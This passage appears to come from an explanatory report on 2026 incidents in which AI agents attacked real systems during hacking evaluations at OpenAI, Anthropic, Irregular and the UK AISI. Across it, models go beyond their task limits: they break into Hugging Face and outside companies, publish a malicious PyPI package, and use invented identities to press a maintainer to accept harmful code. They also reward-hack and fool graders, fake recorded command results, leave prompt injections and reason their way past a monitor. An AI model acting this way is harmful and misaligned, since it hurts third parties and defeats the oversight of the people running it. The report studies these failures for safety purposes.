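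Difficult tasks gave the agents a reason to use what they had learned. The 898 ExploitGym tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Time may explain part of this difference, since an agent that solves its task can finish, while one that cannot has longer to explore. Some tasks were probably impossible, because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be attacked through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board.

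The agents did not need Hugging Face to get a good score. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that within four hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them a universal cheat. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability, so they spent days trying to fool that check. OpenAI's version did not include it, and they could have passed by submitting the flags.

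On July 21, OpenAI said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to steal test solutions, but many of the agents seem to have had a different motive. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. The model judged that about 60 mainly wanted to learn about the grader, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR had no time to check these classifications closely, and an agent could want the records in order to understand the grader. Both motives are forms of reward hacking, but storing the solutions more securely would not have removed the motive to learn about the grader.

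Reward hacking explains less well why some agents gave up their own chances of success to help others. Some volunteered for experiments that could crash their sandboxes or end their runs, so that other agents could learn from the result. Several reasoned that they had already spoiled their own score and had little to lose, but others helped when they still had a lot to lose. OpenAI thinks the cooperation came from training in which agents legitimately worked together through an approved tool. The agents' willingness to end their own runs for the group is hard to reconcile with a general drive to survive.

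The agents usually understood that the attack was outside their assignment. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some refused to take part, but more than 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did, so the agents' awareness of the problem could not replace a monitor.

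METR's assessment has its own limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with some 1,300 very long transcripts, and had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They saw no sign that the model lied to them but could not rule it out. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so that part of the explanation relies on OpenAI's own account.

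The two reports also conflict over how far the agents tampered with their own records. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the recorded result of a command. All the cases it saw were small tests, meant to help fool the grader. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. The monitors may use a different set of logs, but neither report settles this. The agents made no comparable effort to disguise their written reasoning, which often stated their plans openly. That supports OpenAI's view that a monitor reading it would have caught them, at least while models continue to state their plans in their reasoning.

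### Would the public version have done it?

OpenAI argues that its public products are much safer than the setup it tested, citing its later finding that the rate of attacks on surrounding systems "can drop over 100x" under ChatGPT's normal conditions.

The evidence for this figure is thin. The technical report also states the result a second time, referring to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, instead of ChatGPT, and there it describes the experiments as preliminary. Neither version gives the underlying rates or the number of runs, and "can drop" might describe the best result instead of a typical one. No outsider has checked the figure, since METR and OpenAI agreed to leave the effectiveness of safeguards out of the investigation.

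A large reduction is still plausible. The Codex comparison used as its baseline the short, generic instructions that OpenAI gives research models, while the product's instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds. Clear instructions also made a large difference in Anthropic's Siren tests, though much less than a hundredfold.

Even a true hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if 700 would otherwise have joined the attack, seven still would have. According to METR, a single agent found both the working credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. Most of the others joined after it shared its discoveries. OpenAI has not said whether the models in its new measurement had a message board on which to influence one another.

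The claim also groups OpenAI's public filters, which would have spoiled the test, with safeguards that a tester could have kept. The filters would have flagged ExploitGym as dangerous, so they had to be off. But a tester could have instructed the model to stay within bounds and had a second model review risky actions before they ran. Neither safeguard would have stopped the model from showing its skill on the intended target. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tried. OpenAI has since moved such tests to more strictly isolated sandboxes and now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning.

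### Was any person deceived?

Neither investigation found that the agents had tricked an employee of OpenAI or Hugging Face into giving them access. They got in through flawed software and exposed credentials, and they aimed most of their deception at an automatic grader.

The agents considered social engineering. One discovered that it could send email from the application it had taken over at Modal, and proposed asking a dataset's owner for access. It recognised the ethical problem and raised the idea on the message board. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. The objector was evidently willing to use someone else's password, since METR's account gives it the same name as the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

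Some agents mislabeled their work. One used a stolen credential to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as a temporary diagnostic test. Somebody closed the proposal before the change became part of the product, and there is no evidence that the label fooled anyone. METR searched all its transcripts for attempts to deceive humans and found only a few weak examples, though it warned that the search could have missed stronger ones.

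If the agents deceived anyone, it was most likely when they asked for access to restricted datasets on Hugging Face. They received access to a few. One agent chose a stolen account for such a request because it looked more established and so more likely to win approval. METR did not establish whether people or automatic rules approved the successful requests. If a dataset's owner approved a request from a stolen account, the owner was deceived about who was asking, even though the request didn't look like a phishing email.

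The agents in this case appear to have been easier to persuade than the people. One agent had stopped before running unauthorised code at Hugging Face because its task did not allow this. Another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, then posted an approval on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as permission and went ahead.

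## The Claude models that attacked real systems during tests, 2026

OpenAI's disclosure of July 21, 2026 prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own hacking tests. Anthropic found that Claude models had attacked several real organisations without having to escape containment. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

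### How Anthropic found the incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, which covered the full transcripts of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. All three occurred in test environments run by Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the attacks.

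The search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, and identified a fourth incident, from January. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the first three incidents were the only ones.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This result depends on a Claude model recognising misconduct by other Claude models, and one of Anthropic's monitors was poor at recognising it when the company later tested the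 monitor on the worst of the four incidents.

### Three exercises that went wrong

All four incidents began as capture-the-flag tasks. The instructions named a fictional target but set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. The models ran without cyber classifiers, and each worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

The fictional company in Claude Opus 4.7's exercise had almost the same name as a real one. In four runs, the model failed to get the flag from the simulated company, came across the real company's website and attacked it. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' records and deleted an account.

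An internal research model lost its target machine when the test environment shut it down after 24 hours, as configured. While looking for a replacement, the model mistook nearby machines on the internet for other competitors' targets and broke into one of them. It eventually recognised the name of a real company, declared the machine out of scope and stopped.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's testing software. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into an outside organisation's machine, collected credentials, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information. Anthropic considers this the least worrying of the four cases, largely because the model had tried to stop.

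### The harmful package

Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that concerns Anthropic most. It planned a supply-chain attack on its fictional target by getting the target's simulated systems to install a harmful software package. It published the package on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the real public repository from which most Python software is installed.

The model spent most of the session getting an account there. It failed repeatedly, and at one point looked for money to pay for a service it needed. Anthropic said a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise.

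PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them for harmful code. One company's scanner still exposed its credentials to the package, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database. The model was preparing another harmful package when its session ran out of time.

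Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then argued itself out of this concern, partly because the computers around it showed the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the scene was staged. When the security companies' scanners installed the package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

### From operational failure to misalignment

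On July 30, Anthropic judged the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were simulated, a belief the company called arguably reasonable. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, and the instructions had ruled out internet access. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a commentary for the security company Sophos, also treated the disclosure as mainly about containment.

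By September 9, Anthropic had changed its mind and attributed the models' behaviour to two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic conceded that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based only on what Claude had written.

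For part of the new evidence, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results that the network had returned during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, while the original model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the incident. This gap probably overstates the bias, because the copies had not read the instruction that ruled out internet access. The researchers also asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, whereas the original model commented only when it happened to.

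The researchers got better evidence from resampling, in which they took a transcript up to a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and ran the model many times from there to see whether it would act differently. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, they added signs that the network was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still took out-of-bounds actions in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. If the model had attacked only because it thought everything was simulated, it should have become more careful as its doubts about that grew.

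Whether the target was real had some effect on the model's behaviour. When the edited output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

Another experiment inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it. Anthropic suspects that the model's continued activity gave it a kind of momentum, and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. An operator who states the limits only once, at the start of an hours-long session, may therefore get less protection than a short test would suggest.

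The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to the plan, it said they might in up to 88% of its answers, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

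None of this establishes that Mythos 5 knowingly lied about its surroundings. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with tools that translate it into words, and found hints of doubt that were absent from its written reasoning. But these tools can produce made-up explanations, and the company treats the hints as weak evidence.

### A lucky stop and an assumed permission

In July, Anthropic had been somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself once it recognised a real company. McKerchar also found it encouraging that the more advanced model behaved better. But when researchers replayed the transcript from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The original outcome was therefore a poor basis for optimism, although the model might still have stopped later, since a small chance at each step can add up.

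The research model had at least tested at length whether the internet it had reached was real, but it wrongly concluded that somebody had built a sealed replica of the whole internet. In replays, it reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

The most useful result for test designers came from telling this model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In replays that started when the model lost its target, it abandoned the task within four turns every time. In replays that started later, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns in only 40% of runs. The early version of Opus 4.6 had looked for such an exit eight times and found it broken.

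Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It usually said that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. Adding a business registration record as further proof that the company existed made no difference. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access reduced the rate of action against the system from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions only read information. A firmer note from the operator stopped the actions altogether. Better awareness of what is real might therefore have helped the other models but not Opus 4.7, which needed to ask whether it had permission.

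### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic simulated elements of the incidents to compare models. In one scenario, an AI auditor set up a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a harmful package, breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person, as a model had done in AISI's July test. In a second scenario, models had ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox.

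| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox during ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic stresses that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm in roughly 30% of the hacking exercises, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. But the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did so less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that Mythos 5 was an outlier than that the models steadily improved. Progress is clearer in the sandbox scenario. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape, but in its own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried more often.

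Anthropic advises caution about all these rates. The auditor actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, so a fixed test would probably produce lower rates, and nobody knows how often impossible tasks with unclear permissions arise in real use. In every run with severe harm, the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. A model that behaves recklessly in a simulation it has recognised might be more careful on the real internet, but the real incidents give some reason to doubt this, since the models in them wrongly concluded that their situation was fake.

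The results also depend heavily on the test. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in this one, but in some of the Siren scenarios it had used things outside its sandbox without authorisation.

A third scenario was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This result gives some support to OpenAI's explanation of its own incident.

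### Where the biased reasoning came from

Anthropic found no single cause. Many of its training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. During training, Mythos 5 sometimes excused reckless or dishonest acts on mock websites by saying that the sites were not real. This happened in only about 0.025% of training episodes and became rarer as training went on, so training does not seem to have steadily rewarded it.

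Anthropic's decision to leave some exercises out of training probably mattered more. The company had made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one of them with early forms of exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic suspected these exercises made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake. In a later experiment, extra training of this kind reduced the average score for biased reasoning to about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

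Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through an Opus 4.8-based monitor that reviews a model's actions and written reasoning after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. But the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had described the harm in its reasoning, so hiding the reasoning is not a general solution. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which often stated their plans openly, Mythos 5 wrote sincere-sounding arguments that it was doing nothing wrong.

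Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had pursued a goal beyond its task, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. This fits what OpenAI and METR found about motives in the Hugging Face case. It is slightly harder to reconcile with Mythos 5 acknowledging possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic considers the effect small, and changing an answer to suit the reader is much less serious than hiding an attack. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

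### The same fault at OpenAI and Meta

Irregular's mistake also affected other developers. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website during an Irregular test that should have had no internet access. As in the Opus 4.7 case, the fictional target shared its name with a real site. The model exploited a basic vulnerability, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI explained that the model had mistaken the website for part of the simulation. Anthropic first gave the same explanation for its own incidents, but its later experiments complicated that explanation.

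In early August, Meta also disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a test and hacked an outside organisation, according to *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026). Meta attributed this to an error by its evaluation partner. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Irregular described the cases at the three developers as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients.

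Irregular also stressed that no model had escaped a sandbox or done anything sophisticated. The first point is correct, so closing the connection would have been enough to prevent the incidents. But a developer that hires an outside tester depends on that tester's network settings, and one company's error affected the models of three competitors. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside partners to meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

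### Forms, fees and a police tip

Anthropic disclosed more cases on October 9. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on paid or protected data. The models also found a way past the limits of their own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

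Anthropic says that the cases it has identified had minimal effects, and rates them as much less severe than the four attacks. Some of the October cases came from the company's own use of Claude, which suggests that milder boundary-crossing also happens outside tests. This is relevant to Anthropic's September judgement that the behaviour in the four attacks was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to hack anything. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

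## The UK AI Security Institute test in which a model deceived strangers, July 2026

AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet, whereas Irregular had connected Claude by mistake. In late July 2026, one of AISI's agents, running on Claude Mythos 5, used the connection to deceive strangers. Of the incidents of 2026, this comes closest to phishing combined with hacking, because the model was trying to get harmful code into real software and needed a person to accept it. Unlike the models in the phishing experiments, it deceived people without being asked to.

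### An exercise with an open connection

AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It tested seven models on them in 122 runs, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In each run, an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other computers. AISI gave the agents open internet access because a human attacker would have it, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

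AISI found that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions came from nine runs, about one in five of that model's attempts. The number of runs is more informative than the number of actions because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent.

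AISI states that no model escaped its sandbox. The agents explored their surroundings, as they often do, but none tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems.

### Invented people

Deutscher (2026) reported in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* that the agent in the most serious run started with the simulated network and looked elsewhere when its first attempts failed. It had concluded that a machine in the network sometimes contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code and review each other's changes. It planned a supply-chain attack, in which it would get harmful code into a GitHub project for the simulated machine to download. The project it chose was real, and its maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise.

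Anyone could propose a change to the open-source project, but a maintainer decided whether to accept it. The agent proposed a change containing harmful code, and the maintainer refused it. The agent had researched the people who ran the project, and it used several invented identities to press for approval. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It was still pressing for approval when it reached its token limit.

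The agent also sent messages and files, some of them harmful, to real people. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reports that two people received harmful files. Elsewhere, the agent left hidden instructions for AI coding assistants to carry out, a technique called prompt injection. Prompt injection combines the two routes out of containment, because the attacker deceives a piece of software that acts with its user's permissions.

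Another agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, with directions for reusing the accounts and materials it had left there. Later agents found and used these. OpenAI's agents had similarly used a shared package service to exchange messages. AISI's agents had no shared service inside the test, but they could communicate over the open internet even though their sandboxes were separate.

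Risky Bulletin, citing AISI's technical report, says that Mythos 5 sometimes held back from more extensive hacking.

AISI described the incident as the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. But in August it could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. The maintainer was deceived either way, but the agent would have made a serious mistake rather than knowingly lied to a person if it sincerely believed the maintainer was part of the test. AISI and Anthropic both returned to this question in October.

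### A hard task and a faulty prompt

AISI attributed the misbehaviour to the agent's persistence at a hard task and to a fault in its own exercise. In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the task prompt, so the agent wrongly believed it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. An agent in that position has to choose between giving up and breaking the rules, much like the Claude models that could not finish Irregular's exercises. The fault does not fully explain the misbehaviour, which also occurred in some runs where agents had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

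AISI had not instructed the agents to refrain from social engineering or from using the internet against others. AISI said it had previously been unclear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. The omission matters more in a hacking exercise than elsewhere, because the agents' task is to do things that would be wrong outside the exercise.

Outside experts disagreed about how much to blame the model. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and that talk of an AI going rogue can hide the human decisions behind an incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several developers kept choosing unauthorised routes even though the developers have an enormous financial interest in preventing this.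 These points can both be true, since AISI asked for hacking and left the connection open, but it did not ask the model to invent people, and most runs under the same general conditions involved no such behaviour.

Nobody was watching when the model acted, between July 25 and July 28. AISI learned of the actions on the morning of July 28, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network used to hide the source of traffic. Staff then stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the 2026 incidents had different causes but shared a lack of monitoring. Hobbhahn called AISI's experiment good science and reasonable practice, but agreed that a dedicated monitor should have been running from the start.

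AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests afterwards and had changed its test environment by October. By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

### The maintainer who refused

Human code review blocked the change. The maintainer identified it as malicious and refused it, even when the invented supporters argued for it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI found no evidence of real harm and credited this to ordinary good practice, human judgement and caution about AI-generated code.

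According to Red Sky Alliance, GitHub does not run automatic checks on a newcomer's proposed change until a maintainer approves them, which gave the reviewer a chance to catch the code.

No such reviewer checked the harmful package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI during Irregular's exercise, and 15 real systems installed it before PyPI removed it. The two cases differ in many ways, but they suggest that human review before publication can prevent harm that a fast response afterwards only limits.

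Human review has a poorer record among users of Claude Code, who approved nearly everything, and among recipients of phishing emails. The maintainer had some advantages over both groups. The request came from a stranger rather than from a tool the maintainer had chosen to use. More importantly, the maintainer could read the proposed code, and its effects did not depend on who vouched for it. The recipient of a phishing email often has little to go on except the message.

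One maintainer's refusal is still slight evidence of how reliably people would refuse. AISI said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier. AISI had not arranged this vigilance. The maintainer protected the test's operators from its consequences without knowing that a test was taking place.

### Replaying the attack

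On October 23, 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. They had shared transcripts and discussed their findings but reached their conclusions separately. In its first statement, quoted in August in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic had stressed the need to discuss how to evaluate capable agents safely. By October the company was calling the model's behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

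AISI's main experiment restarted Mythos 5 from an edited summary of its earlier work. A model can consider only so much text at once, so during a long session an agent periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit its harmful change, edited it, and let the model continue from it for up to 50 turns. A second AI model invented plausible results for Mythos 5's commands, so nothing reached the real internet.

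The researchers first replaced misleading words in the original summary, such as "personas" for the real people, with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. One excluded the maintainer from the authorised targets. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

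Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with the full set of clarifications. The clarifications made no visible difference to what the model did. The researchers counted a run as continuing the attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to, so not all 25 runs were necessarily completed attacks.

The clarifications made a large difference to the model's answers when it was questioned about the attack. The researchers also gave Mythos 5 the edited summaries and, instead of letting it work, asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked when it was given the same information and left to continue the task.

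The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly found this concerning, but the fall from 25 runs to 3 is just as important. The direct order had this effect after sixteen pieces of information about who the maintainer was had made no difference. AISI had given no such order in July. In Anthropic's earlier experiments, a firm note from the operator had likewise stopped Opus 4.7 altogether.

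The test's design has a weakness similar to one raised in the dispute over Palisade's shutdown tests. The edited summaries still contained the model's plan for the attack, which contradicted the new statements, and the contradiction came up in the model's reasoning in at least one run. An operator would also normally state the limits in the instructions, not in the agent's own notes. The result still counts against Mythos 5, because a cautious agent would stop and ask when it found the contradiction, but clearer instructions in the usual place might have worked better.

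Deutscher describes another replay, in which researchers paused the model just before it submitted the harmful change and warned it of the risks. The model appeared to convince itself that the target was simulated and went ahead. Deutscher attributes this experiment to AISI but quotes Anthropic's researchers to explain the result, so Anthropic may have run it. Those researchers suspect a kind of momentum, in which the model infers from its notes and earlier actions that somebody has already approved what it is doing. Anthropic had suggested something similar about the incidents at Irregular.

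If that is right, the summaries are part of the problem. An agent that resumes from its own notes has only those notes to rely on and cannot ask who approved the work, as a person taking over from a colleague could. In July, the notes described real people as characters in an exercise.

### Other models in the same position

Mythos 5 was the most persistent model, but others also continued the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues ran each of ten models through the replays 225 times, and the models continued the attack in 42% of all runs.

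The researchers closely compared seven models' answers about the attack with their behaviour. All seven consistently answered that the attack would cause harm, but six frequently attacked anyway: Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5.5 never attacked. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation so often that they did not trust the result.

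The gap between what the models answered and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. A model may therefore answer that an attack could hurt somebody while remaining unsure whether this particular maintainer exists. That uncertainty does not excuse continuing the attack, but continuing while unsure is different from attacking a person the model has just called real.

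Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A monitor that flags a run only when the model expresses doubt would have missed the rest.

### Reasons that all pointed one way

When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it reasoned badly. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument they judged clearly invalid and searched the models' answers for them. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model tested.

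In 90% of its answers, the model treated a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a machine, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that the project suited the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching for that theme. Some of its arguments were circular. For example, it reasoned that a proper exercise would never require an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer could not be an outsider, which assumes that the exercise required the attack. In 12% of its answers it cited the date being 2026, as it had during the attack through PyPI, although 2026 was the correct year.

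Every invalid argument that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Poor reasoning alone would probably produce some errors in the other direction. Mythos 5 also made these errors more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that the model probably engaged in motivated reasoning, the same bias that Anthropic had described in September, and that its motive was most likely finishing the task.

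The bias grew as the attack went on. When the researchers questioned the model after every turn in the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, it answered more often in later turns that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave more invalid arguments. New evidence does not explain this change. A separate AI model reviewed the commands' output and judged that it counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs and supported a link in only one.

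The researchers also told models to investigate the maintainer and report back. Mythos 5 concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models usually concluded the maintainer was real. This experiment is harder to interpret because the investigation itself took place in a simulation, and it is unclear what a careful investigator should have concluded.

This evidence is relevant to whether Mythos 5 lied knowingly but does not settle it. The model could recognise the harm, since it gave the right answer when asked at the right moment and given the right facts. While acting, it either did not consider the harm or reasoned its way to the convenient conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete the task, though they had no access to Anthropic's training and call their evidence indirect. They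 also relied heavily on the models' own reasoning and answers, which nobody can fully verify.

### One hundred other exercises

The replays all began from one attack already under way. To test whether models would start such an attack by themselves, AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a stated target. Every exercise opened with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded how far each model went towards a supply-chain attack on someone outside the exercise.

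The table gives the share of runs in which a model reached the last stage and tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. The last column gives the main reason models wrote down for not going that far.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
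| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had rates of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical difficulties. A more capable model with the same attitude might have gone further. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. The rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

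Each exercise began after the legitimate approaches had failed, which is when the July agent began to misbehave, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work or even to an ordinary hacking test. AISI also used Opus 5, one of the models under test, to simulate the outside world and classify the results.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never carried an attack of their own through to delivery, but in the replays both frequently continued an attack that Mythos 5 had begun. This difference matters to any company that lets one agent resume another's work.

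### Better training or better at spotting a test?

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 clearly did better in AISI's exercises. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about why its successors improved. One explanation is that Anthropic trained them better. The other, which AISI has pressed, is that they are better at recognising when they are being tested.

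AISI cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment, because awareness of being tested rose at the same time, though it does not claim that this awareness explains everything. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it would behave well. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility far more often. When the researchers asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, Mythos 5 identified it in 45% of its answers, and the newer models did so more often. The researchers also read Opus 5.5's reasoning in the replays by hand and thought that the same awareness might explain part of its perfect record.

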